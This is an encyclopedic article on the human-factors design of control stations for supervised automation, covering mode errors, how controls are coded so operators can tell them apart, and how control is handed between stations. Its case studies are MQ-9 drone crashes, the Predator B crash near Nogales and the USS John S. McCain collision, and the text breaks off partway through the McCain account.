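# Control stations for supervised autonomous systems: controls, displays and mode awareness

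## Supervisory control, modes and mode error

A control station is the console, or set of consoles, from which a person operates or supervises a machine. It may be on board, like a ship's bridge or a cockpit, or remote, like a drone's ground station. In older stations the operator steered by hand. In most modern ones a computer steers, while the operator sets its goals, watches the result and steps in when something goes wrong. Such automation navigates more consistently than a tired person does. Accidents still happen even when every part of the machine is working, because an operator moves the wrong control or is mistaken about what the automation is doing.

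Engineers call the newer arrangement supervisory control. A person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a computer closes the control loop, repeatedly measuring what the machine is doing, comparing it with the goal and correcting the difference. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an early treatment, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, with particular attention to supervisory control of semi-autonomous systems.

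Suppose an underwater vehicle has to remove a nut from a bolt on the seabed. Under manual control, the operator on the surface moves a handle and the arm copies the movement. The operator closes the control loop by watching the video and correcting any visible errors. Under supervisory control, the operator guides the arm to the nut once and orders its removal. The computer then grips the nut, gives it half a turn, pulls gently and measures the force, repeating this until the nut comes free. The operator watches and can take back control of the arm at any moment, perhaps by pulling the same handle. In that design, pulling the handle moves the arm under manual control but interrupts the computer under supervisory control.

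Supervisory control also changes the operator's job. In *Errors in Human Performance* (1980), the psychologist Donald Norman described the new operators as more like managers than skilled manipulators of controls, and warned that too little was known about what information they needed and in what form.

### What a mode is

A mode is a state of the system that determines how it behaves and what a given operator input will do. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) calls it the system's "manner of behavior". A simple machine is in one mode at a time, and input from a person or another machine can move it to the next. A complex system has several subsystems, each with its own modes, so its state at any moment is a list of all the active modes, which the paper calls a vector. A drone, for example, might be holding altitude and following its stored route with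 its camera locked on a target. An operator may be right about one of these modes and wrong about the others.

The word "mode" has two meanings that are easily confused. One is the interface mode, which determines what an input does. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a universal remote control with one set of buttons for a television, a stereo, a cable box and a video recorder. A viewer presses "VCR" and starts a film. When the telephone rings, the viewer presses "mute", but nothing happens, because muting is a television command and the remote is still set to control the video recorder. Nothing on the remote shows which device it is controlling, so the viewer has to remember the last selection.

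An automation mode determines the machine's goal, with or without operator input. Andre and Degani illustrated this with a car's cruise control and distinguished five levels at which driver and machine can share speed control.

| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls speed |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Controls speed |
| 3 | On, speed set, but disengaged by the brake | Controls speed |
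| 4 | On, speed set and engaged, but overridden | Holds a higher speed with the accelerator |
| 5 | On, speed set, engaged and active | Idle |

Degani had experienced the problem with this design himself. In slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By his exit he had forgotten about the cruise control, and he lifted his foot to coast down the ramp. Just below 40, the cruise control took over, and the jolt made him lose control of the car as it entered an intersection, which was luckily empty.

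Level 4 is an example of an armed mode, which the operator has selected but which takes effect only when a set condition is met. Lifting the foot at level 2 let the car slow down, whereas at level 4 cruise control took over once the car had slowed to the set speed. The car had no indicator to show that cruise control was engaged, and its switches were in the same position at both levels. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told from the controls which of these would happen. The driver would have had to remember the system's state, and Andre and Degani argue that a design should not depend on the driver's memory.

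In a cockpit, one setting can be both kinds of mode at once. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through the same display. The active mode determines both how the system interprets the number and what the aircraft then tries to hold. "Two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees" looked almost the same on that display, though they are hard to confuse when spoken aloud.

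### Mode error, from text editors to cockpits

A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode. The name comes from text editors. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, explained that these editors had one mode for entering text and another for commands, and that people frequently typed text in command mode and commands in text mode. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and then made the deletion impossible to undo.

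Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents of all kinds, about 200 of them from his own collection. Most of the mode errors in his collection came from using computers, which may partly reflect who collected them. He also listed aircraft autopilots and digital watches among the devices whose displays or buttons change meaning with the mode.

Some designers concluded that text editors should have no modes. In a modeless editor, a typed letter is always text, so the user has no mode to forget. By 1974, according to the technology magazine New Atlas, Larry Tesler and Tim Mott were building an editor called Gypsy, in which the user selected text by dragging across it and could then copy and paste it. Tesler later described the work in *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*. In *Modes*, a section of his book *The Humane Interface*, Jef Raskin called modes a significant source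 of errors and confusion and complained that designers seldom tried to do without them.

Designers have less room to cut modes in supervisory control, because an aircraft has to climb, cruise and descend, and the best way to do each varies with the circumstances. Sarter and Woods recommend fewer and simpler modes, but they concede that customers' different needs and the different methods for saving fuel or gaining precision push designers toward more modes and more complex ones. The flight management system they studied, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed path from takeoff to landing, gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude.

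They also argued that the idea of mode error, developed in studies of text editors, was too narrow for such machines. A text editor does nothing until its user types, and the user sets the pace. A mistake about the mode therefore does harm only when the user acts, which makes it an error of commission. A flight management system can change mode when the pilot presses a button, but also when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or when the system is preventing an unsafe manoeuvre. A change that the operator did not directly command at that moment is an indirect mode change. Indirect changes make errors of omission possible, in which the machine enters a mode that does not suit the situation and the operator, unaware of the change, fails to intervene. Degani made this kind of error on the ramp. Lifting his foot was the right way to slow the car, but he did not switch off the cruise control.

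Operators of early automated systems could usually catch a wrong input because its effect showed up quickly. A system that carries out long sequences on its own may not show the effect of a wrong setting until much later, which makes the error harder to catch.

Sarter and Woods shifted attention from individual wrong actions to mode awareness, which they define as the supervisor's ability "to track and to anticipate" what the automation does. This means knowing which mode the system is in, what it will do in that mode and what will cause the mode to change.

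Their evidence came from pilots' reports of surprises in airline service, observations of pilots training for highly automated aircraft, and an experiment. In the experiment, twenty airline pilots flew a mission in a part-task simulator, with events designed to probe what they knew about the automation. During one event, an aborted takeoff, 65 per cent of the pilots were not aware that the autothrottle was controlling engine thrust, so they did not disconnect it to gain full manual control. In the debriefing, 15 per cent of these pilots could describe the modes that had been active; they had known the facts but had not managed to use them in time. Only four of the twenty pilots handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had been following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

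The study tested twenty pilots in a scenario built to expose weak spots, so it cannot show how often such lapses happen on ordinary flights. The problems appeared mainly in abnormal situations under time pressure. But reports from airline service pointed to the same difficulties, and a pilot rejecting a takeoff has no time to work out what the autothrottle is doing.

### Where mode awareness breaks down

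Degani and colleagues trace mode problems to three sources: misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in that mode, and failing to predict the consequences of the next transition. The simulator study contains an example of each.

The pilots who did not know that the autothrottle was in control had misidentified the current state of the system. A different problem arises when an operator can read a mode's name but does not understand how the mode behaves. When the simulator removed the glide slope (the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway) during the final approach, about half the pilots did not know how this would affect the flight management system's behaviour, and they could not explain it afterwards. Pilots also had trouble with prediction, as only five participants knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode, which flies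 the aircraft away from an abandoned landing, was available.

The remedy depends on which of these has gone wrong. A clear label for the active mode helps an operator who has misidentified it, but does little for one who reads "go-around" correctly and misunderstands what the aircraft will then do, and it gives no warning of a change that is still thirty seconds away. Sarter and Woods blame the combination of faulty mental models and opaque indications. They ask for better displays and for training in which pilots practise using their knowledge in realistic situations, since the aborted takeoff had shown that being able to recite it was not enough.

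### The wrong mode and the wrong control

An operator can also know the mode and still take hold of the wrong lever. Norman's terms help to distinguish this from a mode error, although he classed both as slips, which are errors in carrying out an intention, rather than mistakes, which are errors in forming one. He called reaching for the wrong control a description error, in which the person's internal description of the intended act is too vague to pick out one object from several similar ones. His examples include a motorcyclist who meant to press the brake pedal with the right foot and pushed the gear lever with the left, a driver who meant to put the car into gear and switched on the headlights in daylight, and a photographer who meant to press the button that turned off the light meter and took a picture instead.

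An operator has made a mode error if the same movement of the same control would have been correct in another mode. The error is a wrong-control slip if looking down at their hand would show the operator that they had not meant to make that movement. The loss of the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS *Manawanui* in 2024 involved a mode error, because the bridge crew did not realise that the autopilot was on. The crash of an MQ-9 drone at Syracuse, New York, involved a wrong-control slip, because the pilot moved the wrong lever.

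Mode errors and description errors need different remedies. Norman drew design rules from his classification of errors in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983). *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, a later collection of published guidelines, summarises them, recommending better feedback for mode errors and better system configuration for description errors. At a control station, better configuration means levers that differ in shape and position, so that an operator cannot easily confuse them by hand. This does not help an operator who has chosen the correct lever but misunderstands what it will do, and a prominent mode display does not prevent an operator from reaching for the neighbouring lever by mistake.

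People also detect mode errors differently. Norman held that people catch a slip only when they become aware of a discrepancy between what they intended and what they did. A pilot who has grabbed the wrong lever can see that discrepancy by looking at his hand. After a mode error, he has made the movement he intended, so checking his hand reveals nothing, and the evidence has to come from the machine.

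Real incidents do not always fit a single category. Norman notes that turning the starter of a car whose engine is already running could count as either repeating a step or a mode error, and that most slips have more than one cause. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, adds that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the configuration and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

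### Automation surprise

An automation surprise occurs when the system does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Andre and Degani complained that everybody used the phrase although it was ill-defined. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, described it as a sequence of events. First, what the crew think the automation is set up to do begins to differ from its actual setup, perhaps because of a mode error or an indirect mode change. For a while nothing reveals the mismatch. The crew are surprised when the aircraft's behaviour no longer fits their expectations.

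In the simulator study, several pilots entered new targets for the flight path but did not activate a mode to achieve them. The aircraft carried on as before, and the pilots could not see why. Sarter and Woods's interpretation is that the pilots had assumed entering the targets was enough, as telling a human colleague would have been.

Woods and Sarter found that the risk is greatest when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator does not fully understand it, and feedback about what it is doing and will do next is weak. They also found that crews generally discover the gap in their understanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, for example when it flies past the point where it should have begun its descent or through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then they have lost some of the time available for recovery,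 but they usually correct the problem before it does harm.

Researchers and critics disagree about whether to blame the crew or the design for mode errors. Woods and Sarter quote a critic, La Burthe, who attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" partly to "clear misuse of automation". Woods and Sarter themselves regard such events as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, to which design and training both contribute. The cruise control is a strong case for looking at the design, because when two states look identical from the operator's seat, training cannot help the operator see which one is active.

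## Telling the controls apart

A pilot who is watching the runway, or a camera's picture of it, seldom looks down to find a lever. The pilot reaches for where it should be and judges by position, shape and movement whether it is the right one. If two levers are close together and feel alike, the pilot can easily move the wrong one, which Norman calls a description error, and may notice only when the aircraft responds.

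During the Second World War, American bomber pilots who meant to raise the flaps after landing sometimes retracted the landing gear instead, and the aircraft dropped onto its belly. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at the Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory, noticed that the two controls in the B-17 were side by side and nearly identical. Pilots of the C-47 transport, whose controls were arranged differently, seldom made the mistake. Chapanis fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the landing-gear control and a flap-shaped wedge to the flap control so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. Airliner cockpits still use this scheme.

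Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists at the same laboratory, studied the wider problem in 1947 using 460 accounts of errors that pilots had made with cockpit controls. In about half of them, the pilot had mistaken one control for another. The pilots chose which episodes to describe, so this share of remembered errors is weak evidence of how often such errors happened. But carelessness is a poor explanation when so many trained pilots mix up the same pairs of controls.

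### What a designer can do

Separation and shape help operators tell controls apart without looking. If two controls are far enough apart, an operator reaching for one will not grab the other by mistake, and distinct shapes let the operator check by touch which control they are holding. Colour and labels have to be seen. Colour can be recognised at a glance, but it is of little use in dim light or to a colour-blind operator. A label has to be read, so it helps someone looking for an unfamiliar control more than someone halfway through a practised movement.

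Direction of movement can help operators tell controls apart once they start to move one. They expect a lever to move in the direction of its effect, as when pushing the throttle forward adds power. If the lever they have grabbed only moves the other way, they have a moment to notice the mistake.

Operators will sometimes reach for the wrong control, and other devices make it harder to do damage when they do. A guard is a cover, gate or latch that the operator must lift before the control will move. A detent is a notch that holds a lever in place until the operator pulls harder. An interlock is hardware or software that blocks a command unless some condition holds, for example that the aircraft is on the ground. Each of these delays an operator who does want the control. A flat touchscreen has no shapes or notches that the operator can feel.

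### One lever in two crashes

The MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller-driven military drone. A pilot and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras, fly it from a ground control station. One of the pilot's levers moves the flaps. Another, the condition lever, controls the engine's fuel supply and the propeller. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash in the Seychelles describes its three positions. With the lever fully forward, the engine runs. The middle position closes a valve and cuts off the fuel. The rearmost position also feathers the propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the air so that the aircraft can glide farther.

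In that crash, on 4 April 2012, the pilot took off with the flaps extended and did not raise them at the usual point in the climb. When he switched on the automatic speed hold, a warning sounded and the message "Flaps Override" appeared. The sensor operator read the message out at 09:26:30, and the pilot acknowledged it. He needed to move the flap lever, but at 09:26:34 he pulled back the condition lever instead, and the engine stopped. The sensor operator had seen him move a lever but had not seen which one, and called out the engine failure eight seconds later. The pilot never moved the flap lever. After the aircraft had gone into the sea, he pointed out to a colleague that the lever was still in its takeoff position.

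The board classified the pilot's action as a procedural error and found that his limited recent practice had contributed substantially. He had more than 900 hours in the MQ-9 but had done only one launch in the previous 60 days.

Eight years later a pilot in New York mixed up the same two levers. On 25 June 2020 an MQ-9A of the Air National Guard was taking off from Syracuse on a training flight. The pilot applied takeoff power at 13:23:41 Universal Time, according to *USAF MQ-9A Reaper Lever Confusion*, an account of the investigation by the safety consultancy Aerossurance. Once the aircraft was airborne, the pilot had to push the flap lever forward to reduce the flaps. Instead, at 13:24:21, about seven seconds after liftoff, the pilot pulled the condition lever back and cut off the fuel.

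Both crew members missed the message "Check Condition Lever". When the pilot realised that the engine had lost power, the crew began the emergency procedure for engine failure. The procedure called for the condition lever, but the pilot pulled the flap lever all the way back. About 21 seconds after losing power, the aircraft came down, hit the runway lights, spun 180 degrees and stopped some 600 feet past the end of the runway, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Mixed Up MQ-9 Controls in June 2020 Crash*. Nobody was hurt, and the damage came to $6.085 million.

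The accident board found that the accident happened because the pilot mistook one lever for the other. It also found that the design of the ground control station had contributed. The two levers were the same colour and about an inch apart, with no guards and no labels to tell them apart.

The Syracuse pilot had 705 hours in the MQ-9 and was a qualified instructor, so inexperience explains that accident less well than the one in the Seychelles. The confusion was foreseeable, because the Air Force had already lost an aircraft to it in 2012. In 2020 the console at Syracuse still had no marking, colour or guard to separate the two levers. Two accidents are too few to establish how often pilots confuse the levers, and many MQ-9 takeoffs have gone well with the same layout.

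### Which remedies would have worked

The Syracuse pilot confused the flap and condition levers twice. During the takeoff the pilot meant to take the flap lever but took the condition lever, and in the emergency did the reverse. A remedy for one error does not always prevent the other. The table covers the remedies on the board's list and some others. Its entries are inferences from the sequence of events, not trial results.

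| Remedy | Fuel cut-off during takeoff | Flap lever pulled in the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Labels (on the board's list) | Only if the pilot looked down | Only if the pilot looked down |
| Different colours (on the list) | Perhaps, with a quick glance | Perhaps, with a quick glance |
| Guard on the condition lever (on the list) | Very likely | Unlikely, because the hand was on the other lever |
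| Different shapes | Likely | Likely |
| Wider separation | Likely | Likely |
| Interlock on the fuel valve in flight | Very likely | No |

A guard on the fuel control is the strongest protection against cutting off the fuel by mistake, because the pilot's hand would have met an obstacle that a flap lever doesn't have. It does much less for a pilot who has taken hold of the flap lever by mistake, who might at best notice that there was no guard to lift. Giving the controls different shapes and placing them farther apart is less certain to stop either error, but would have helped prevent both, and shape coding had been available since 1943.

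Cutting off the fuel was the error that caused the loss of the aircraft. Pulling the condition lever fully back in the emergency would have feathered the propeller and lengthened the glide, but it would not have restarted the engine.

Labels and colour would also have been useful after the engine failed, because when two levers look different, an operator who glances at their hand is more likely to notice that they have moved the wrong one.

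The console already had two of the cheaper protections, direction of movement and a detent. The pilot needed to push the flap lever forward. The condition lever was already fully forward, so pushing it by mistake would have done nothing, but the pilot pulled it. U.S. Air Force investigators in the Seychelles case noted that the computer closes the fuel valve when the lever is about a third of the way back, and that there is a detent at that point. The detent did not stop the pilot. It can keep a lever from drifting or being knocked out of position, but a pilot who means to move a lever expects some resistance and pulls through it.

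An interlock could have kept the fuel valve open while the engine was running normally and the aircraft was climbing, unless the pilot confirmed the command. But pilots sometimes need to stop an engine at once, and the Seychelles flight shows how a confirmation step can go wrong in an emergency. To lower the MQ-9's landing gear, the pilot moves a handle, reads the message "Ready To Lower Landing Gear" and then pulls a trigger on the control stick. As the aircraft approached the runway with its engine stopped, the Seychelles pilot moved the handle and announced that the gear was coming down, but never pulled the trigger.

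The message stayed on his display for the rest of the flight. A technician who walked into the station noticed it too late for anyone to act. The aircraft struck the runway on its belly, and the brakes had no effect because they work only with the gear down. It skidded, rose about 40 feet into the air and came down in the sea. The investigators recreated the flight in a simulator and found that the aircraft could have landed successfully with the gear extended. The board listed the crew's failure to complete and check the gear extension as a second cause of the accident, alongside the fuel cut-off.

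### A throttle with a hidden setting

Shape, colour and labels reliably indicate what a lever does only if it does the same thing every time. An MQ-9 crashed in Nevada on 5 December 2012 because its throttle did not work consistently in this way. The pilot moved the correct lever in the correct direction, but the engine went into full reverse.

The ground station could control either the MQ-9 or an older drone, the MQ-1 Predator, and technicians had to adjust the throttles when they switched it from one to the other. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* traced the accident to this adjustment. Two contractors had done the work the day before, one at each seat, following the same instructions. The throttle at the sensor operator's seat was set correctly, but the one at the pilot's seat was not. The manufacturer, General Atomics, found that it could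 produce the fault by holding the throttle fully forward during steps that required it to be fully back. A throttle set up this way behaves correctly at both ends of its travel but commands full reverse thrust everywhere in between.

The fault stayed hidden for nearly an hour after the crew took control because the flight software, by design, ignored the throttle while the autopilot's altitude hold was on. At 02:58 Universal Time the pilot switched altitude hold off to descend by hand from a layer of cloud. The throttle was fully forward and the engine ran normally. When the aircraft reached 143 knots, he pulled the throttle back to slow down, and the engine went into reverse. The speed hold was still on and pitched the nose down to 15 degrees below the horizon to maintain airspeed.

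Later the pilot switched altitude hold on again, and normal thrust returned. The warning "Closed Loop Power – failed" also appeared. Neither he, the sensor operator nor the instructor in the station had seen it before. The sensor operator read out the instructions for clearing it. Following them, the pilot switched altitude hold off, and the engine went back into reverse.

This happened five times in about eleven minutes. Once, the pilot mistook the dive for an uncommanded movement and began the checklist for loss of control, whose first step switched off the speed hold and the stall protection. The last time, he had moved the throttle back only to 96 per cent. The nose was trimmed three degrees up and his attention was elsewhere, so he did not notice how fast the aircraft was slowing. It stalled at 68 knots. Twelve seconds later the station lost its link to the aircraft, which crashed in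 an unpopulated area.

The only direct sign of reverse thrust was the word "BETA", in small white letters at the right of the pilot's head-up display. The word appears routinely on the ground and during takeoff and landing, so it was not a warning. A separate crew had launched this aircraft, and crews who take over in mid-flight rarely see the word. The pilot noticed it and discussed it with the instructor about two minutes before the crash, but did not recognise that the engine was in reverse. His other display showed thrust only from 0 to 100 per cent, with no negative values.

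The board put more weight on procedure than on design. It named three causes: the throttle setting was faulty, the pilot omitted the checklists that would have exposed it, and he allowed the aircraft to stall. The pilot had wanted more time for mission planning, so he had asked a colleague to prepare the station. The colleague did not complete the throttle check, and the pilot skipped it when he arrived. The lead technician had also signed off the station without checking the setting properly. The pilot and his colleague were both experienced and were qualified instructors. When the investigators watched another experienced crew prepare a station in the simulator, the full sequence of checks took 13 minutes.

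It is fair to criticise the skipped checks and the missing reverse-thrust warning, which the board listed among the human factors. But the design also left people as the only defence against a bad calibration. Software could have compared the throttles at the two seats, or rejected a setting that gave full reverse over almost all of the throttle's travel. A clearer label on the throttle would not have helped, because the pilot knew which lever he was holding.

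A lever's function can also depend on which console the pilot is using. In the Predator B crash near Nogales, Arizona, a pilot changed consoles without matching the lever positions and shut off the fuel.

### When left becomes right

Some early military drones had controls whose effect, as the pilot saw it, depended on which way the aircraft was flying. An external pilot watched the aircraft directly and flew it with joysticks on a hand-held box. When the aircraft flew away from the pilot, moving the stick to the right sent it to the pilot's right. When it flew towards the pilot, the same movement sent it to the pilot's left, so the pilot had to reverse every left or right correction, often while trying to land.

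In *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, a study for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, Williams (2006) called this a violation of motion compatibility, the principle that a control should always have the same effect from the operator's point of view. He thought it was probably the main reason for external pilots' difficulties. Of the accidents involving human factors in the Army's Hunter drone, 47 per cent occurred during landing and another 20 per cent involved external pilots' errors during takeoff. With the Pioneer, which also used external pilots, 68 per cent of such accidents involved their difficulties landing.

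These figures are consistent with the reversal explanation but do not separate it from other possible causes. Landing is difficult however the pilot controls the aircraft, and the figures include no comparison with pilots who landed the same drones from a control station. Reversal also cannot fully explain the Hunter's takeoff accidents, because an aircraft taking off usually flies away from the pilot, so its left and right match the pilot's.

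Better coding of the sticks would not solve the reversal problem, since external pilots know which stick they are holding. Williams reviewed three alternative controls that Quigley, Goodrich and Beard had designed and tested in 2004. With one, the pilot tilted a hand-held model of the aircraft and the real aircraft copied the tilt. It gave the fastest response but did not remove the reversal. Another was a display that showed the aircraft's wings from behind, whichever way it was flying. This made left and right consistent, but the pilot had to keep refocusing between the display and the sky. Voice commands also solved the problem if the pilot used compass directions, such as "go north", but they were slower and less reliable than the other controls.

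Several drone programmes dropped the external pilot. They automated takeoff and landing, or gave the job to a pilot inside the control station, who sees the view from the aircraft and so doesn't have to deal with reversed controls. But that pilot has a narrow view, no sense of motion and a delay between moving the stick and seeing the result. MQ-9 pilots told the U.S. Air Force investigators in Nevada that over a satellite link this delay could feel like "a couple of seconds". Crews therefore use a direct radio link for takeoff and landing, and steer through the autopilot instead of the stick for most of the rest of the flight.

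## Handing control from one station to another

Many vehicles have more than one control station. Transfer of control means moving authority over a vehicle or function from one station or operator to another. For example, one crew may launch an MQ-9 and hand it over in flight to another crew that flies the mission. Sailors can steer a warship from the bridge or, if battle damage disables the bridge, from a compartment near the stern. During a transfer, the machine should respond to only one of the two sets of controls. The wrong station may end up with control, or the right station may receive it with its levers in the wrong positions.

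### The steps of a transfer

A safe transfer has five steps: requesting control, matching the control positions, accepting control, confirming who now has it, and providing a way to hand it back. For example, if a sailor is holding a ship's wheel five degrees to the right to counter a current, a colleague taking over the steering at another station should first set the wheel there to the same position.

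The request specifies which function to transfer and which station should receive it. A station often controls several functions, such as the steering and two engines. If the request is vague or the menu is confusing, the crew can transfer a function they meant to leave where it was.

Suppose an operator is steering a ship with the wheel turned five degrees to the right. Before taking over at a second station, a colleague turns the wheel there to the same angle, because a control's position becomes an order as soon as its station takes over. If the second wheel is centred, the rudder will swing to the centre although nobody has moved either wheel. Operators can follow a checklist and match the controls by hand, or software can block the transfer until the controls match. In what control engineers call a bumpless transfer, software starts the new station from the old station's last order,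 so that nothing changes until the new operator moves a control.

The first sailor keeps control until the colleague accepts it, usually by pressing a button. This prevents control from going to a station where nobody is ready for it. Requiring both people to press a button also prevents one station from taking control without the other's knowledge.

Confirmation guards against two people each believing that the other is steering. The new operator announces "I have steering", every display shows which station is in control, and the new operator moves the wheel slightly and watches for a response. The same steps apply when an operator passes several vehicles to a colleague, though each vehicle has its own settings to match.

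A station should be able to take back control quickly if a transfer goes wrong. This can't depend on the other station's consent, because that station may be on fire, unresponsive or unstaffed. Similarly, eCFR's *Manual alternate control systems*, a U.S. shipping rule for automated machinery, requires the manual alternative to work in an emergency and include a way to override automatic controls and interlocks.

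Requiring agreement for every transfer can prevent an operator from taking control back, but an operator who can take control at any time can also do so by accident. One compromise is to require both operators' agreement for ordinary transfers and to provide a separate, clearly marked emergency control that works without it.

The U.S. Navy has collected near misses that show how easily these steps fail. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a warship that was leaving its pier when the helmsman turned the wheel and the rudders did not respond. The crew had left steering control at the stern station (aft steering) after checks the day before. When the helmsman sounded the alarm, the sailor at aft steering tried to take control but sent it to the bridge instead. The crew needed up to 20 minutes to find the error.

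In another near miss, two ships were steaming side by side to transfer supplies when a civilian mariner at aft steering mistook a ringing telephone for the steering alarm and took control without the bridge's permission. In a third incident, the new helmsman at a change of watch assumed that the autopilot was on when the ship was in hand steering, the reverse of the mistake on HMNZS *Manawanui*. The ship wandered about 40 degrees off course towards a tug and its tow before the navigator noticed. The steering gear was working in all three cases.

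### The Predator B crash near Nogales

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone, the type the U.S. Air Force flies as the MQ-9, crashed about ten nautical miles northwest of the airport at Nogales, Arizona. It came down within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody. The drone belonged to U.S. Customs and Border Protection, which used it to patrol the border, and a pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it. It had taken off eight hours earlier, according to AeroSafety World (2007).

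The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency. The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, while a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the other, the payload console. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could switch control of the aircraft to the payload console.

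Both consoles had a condition lever, but its function depended on which console was flying the aircraft.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the payload console while it runs the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris wider |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Feathers the propeller | Narrows the iris |

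Camera operators usually left the payload console's condition lever in the middle position. This was harmless when the console controlled the camera, but would stop the engine if the console took over the aircraft. The checklist for a console failure therefore required the pilot to match the controls before switching control to the payload console, by pushing its condition lever forward.

That night the pilot's console locked up. He phoned his instructor, who was in a building across the ramp, then moved to the payload console and switched control to it without consulting the checklist or matching the levers. Recorded data confirmed that the payload console's condition lever was in the middle position, so switching control closed the fuel valve and stopped the engine.

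The lever's function changed from setting the iris to commanding fuel while its position stayed the same. This is an interface mode, like those on a universal remote control. Distinctive shapes and colours would not have prevented what happened, because the pilot did not take hold of the wrong lever.

The pilot then noticed that the aircraft was losing altitude but did not know why. The pilot's console normally showed engine readings on its head-up display and turned them red if they fell too low. The payload console did not usually show flight data there, because camera operators did not need it. The pilot said that none appeared after the switch. A lower screen showed engine faults, but it mixed them with other highlighted warnings in no order of urgency. The station also used the same alarm tone for every fault.

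Unlike the first console, the second had not frozen, but the pilot could not easily tell because the head-up display was blank. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

Instead, he started the procedure that sends the aircraft along its lost-link route, the stored path it flies by itself after losing its data connection. But the aircraft was now running on its battery and had shut down its satellite link and its transponder, which identifies it to air traffic control. It glided down along this route until terrain blocked its direct radio link. Further attempts to reconnect failed. The aircraft could not reopen the fuel valve and restart the engine by itself.

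#### What the NTSB blamed and what it wanted changed

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist when switching consoles and the absence of a flight instructor from the ground station. The border agency had approved this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. The contributing factors were repeated, unresolved console lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and the agency's inadequate supervision of the drone programme.

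The pilot could fairly be criticised for how he handled the emergency. The flight manual called for a technician to replace the camera operator and help with the checklist. A technician was there, but the pilot moved to the payload console himself. He had also flown this aircraft, the Predator B, for only 27 hours, compared with 519 in the older Predator A, whose console has no condition lever.

The same fault had occurred in July 2004, when the crew of a very similar General Atomics drone, an Altair operated by the U.S. Coast Guard, cut off the fuel while switching operating positions. The engine stopped, but the crew restarted it. The border agency was still relying on a checklist to prevent this error. The NTSB judged that giving one lever two functions could create an unsafe condition whenever a crew did not follow the procedure.

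Crews also had to use the backup console more often than they should have. The station's log recorded nine lockups in three months, two of them before takeoff on the day of the accident. The agency and the manufacturer had come to treat lockups as routine and cleared them by switching the power off and on. After the last lockup before the flight, technicians swapped the two consoles' main processor boards. The NTSB warned that such a swap could move the fault to the backup.

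The NTSB addressed 17 recommendations to the border agency, and several concerned the station directly. It asked the agency to have General Atomics modify the system to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns. It also asked for clear visual and audible warnings of engine failures and console lockups, ranked by urgency, and for a fix to the cause of the lockups. It recommended training the crew to proficiency in emergency procedures and keeping a backup pilot, or someone equally capable, readily available.

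After the crash, designers proposed blocking any transfer between consoles whose levers disagreed. The NTSB could not assess the change because neither the agency nor the manufacturer had released the details. Such a block would probably have saved the aircraft if it had told the pilot which lever to move. It also has to work when one console has failed, since that is when the crew needs it. A block that needed lever positions from a frozen console might prevent the pilot from transferring control away from that console. The block could avoid this problem by comparing the second console's levers with the aircraft's actual state, which in this case was an open fuel valve and a running engine.

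### The steering modes on the USS *John S. McCain*

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned across the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait, and the ships collided at about 05:24. Ten American sailors died and another 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The steering gear had not failed, but the crew believed they had lost steering.

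A helmsman steers the destroyer from a station on the bridge called the helm. At the lee helm, the station next to it, a second sailor can control the engines. About a year earlier, the Navy had replaced the ship's traditional controls with Northrop Grumman's Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which had touchscreens at both stations and let either station control steering and speed.

Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, explain that in the ship's normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moved to another station only after the sailors at both stations had pressed a button. They add that backup manual mode gave the bridge more direct control of the rudders but removed this safeguard. The system automatically offered control to the other steering stations, and a sailor at any of them could accept it without the helmsman's agreement.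 Paradies (2017) quotes the Navy's report: "the offer of control existed at all the other control stations."

The designers chose this arrangement so that sailors elsewhere could take over without waiting for the bridge to agree if an attack destroyed it. But backup mode also allowed such takeovers when the bridge was intact and fully crewed, so a crew that wanted more direct steering had to give up the protection against an accidental transfer.

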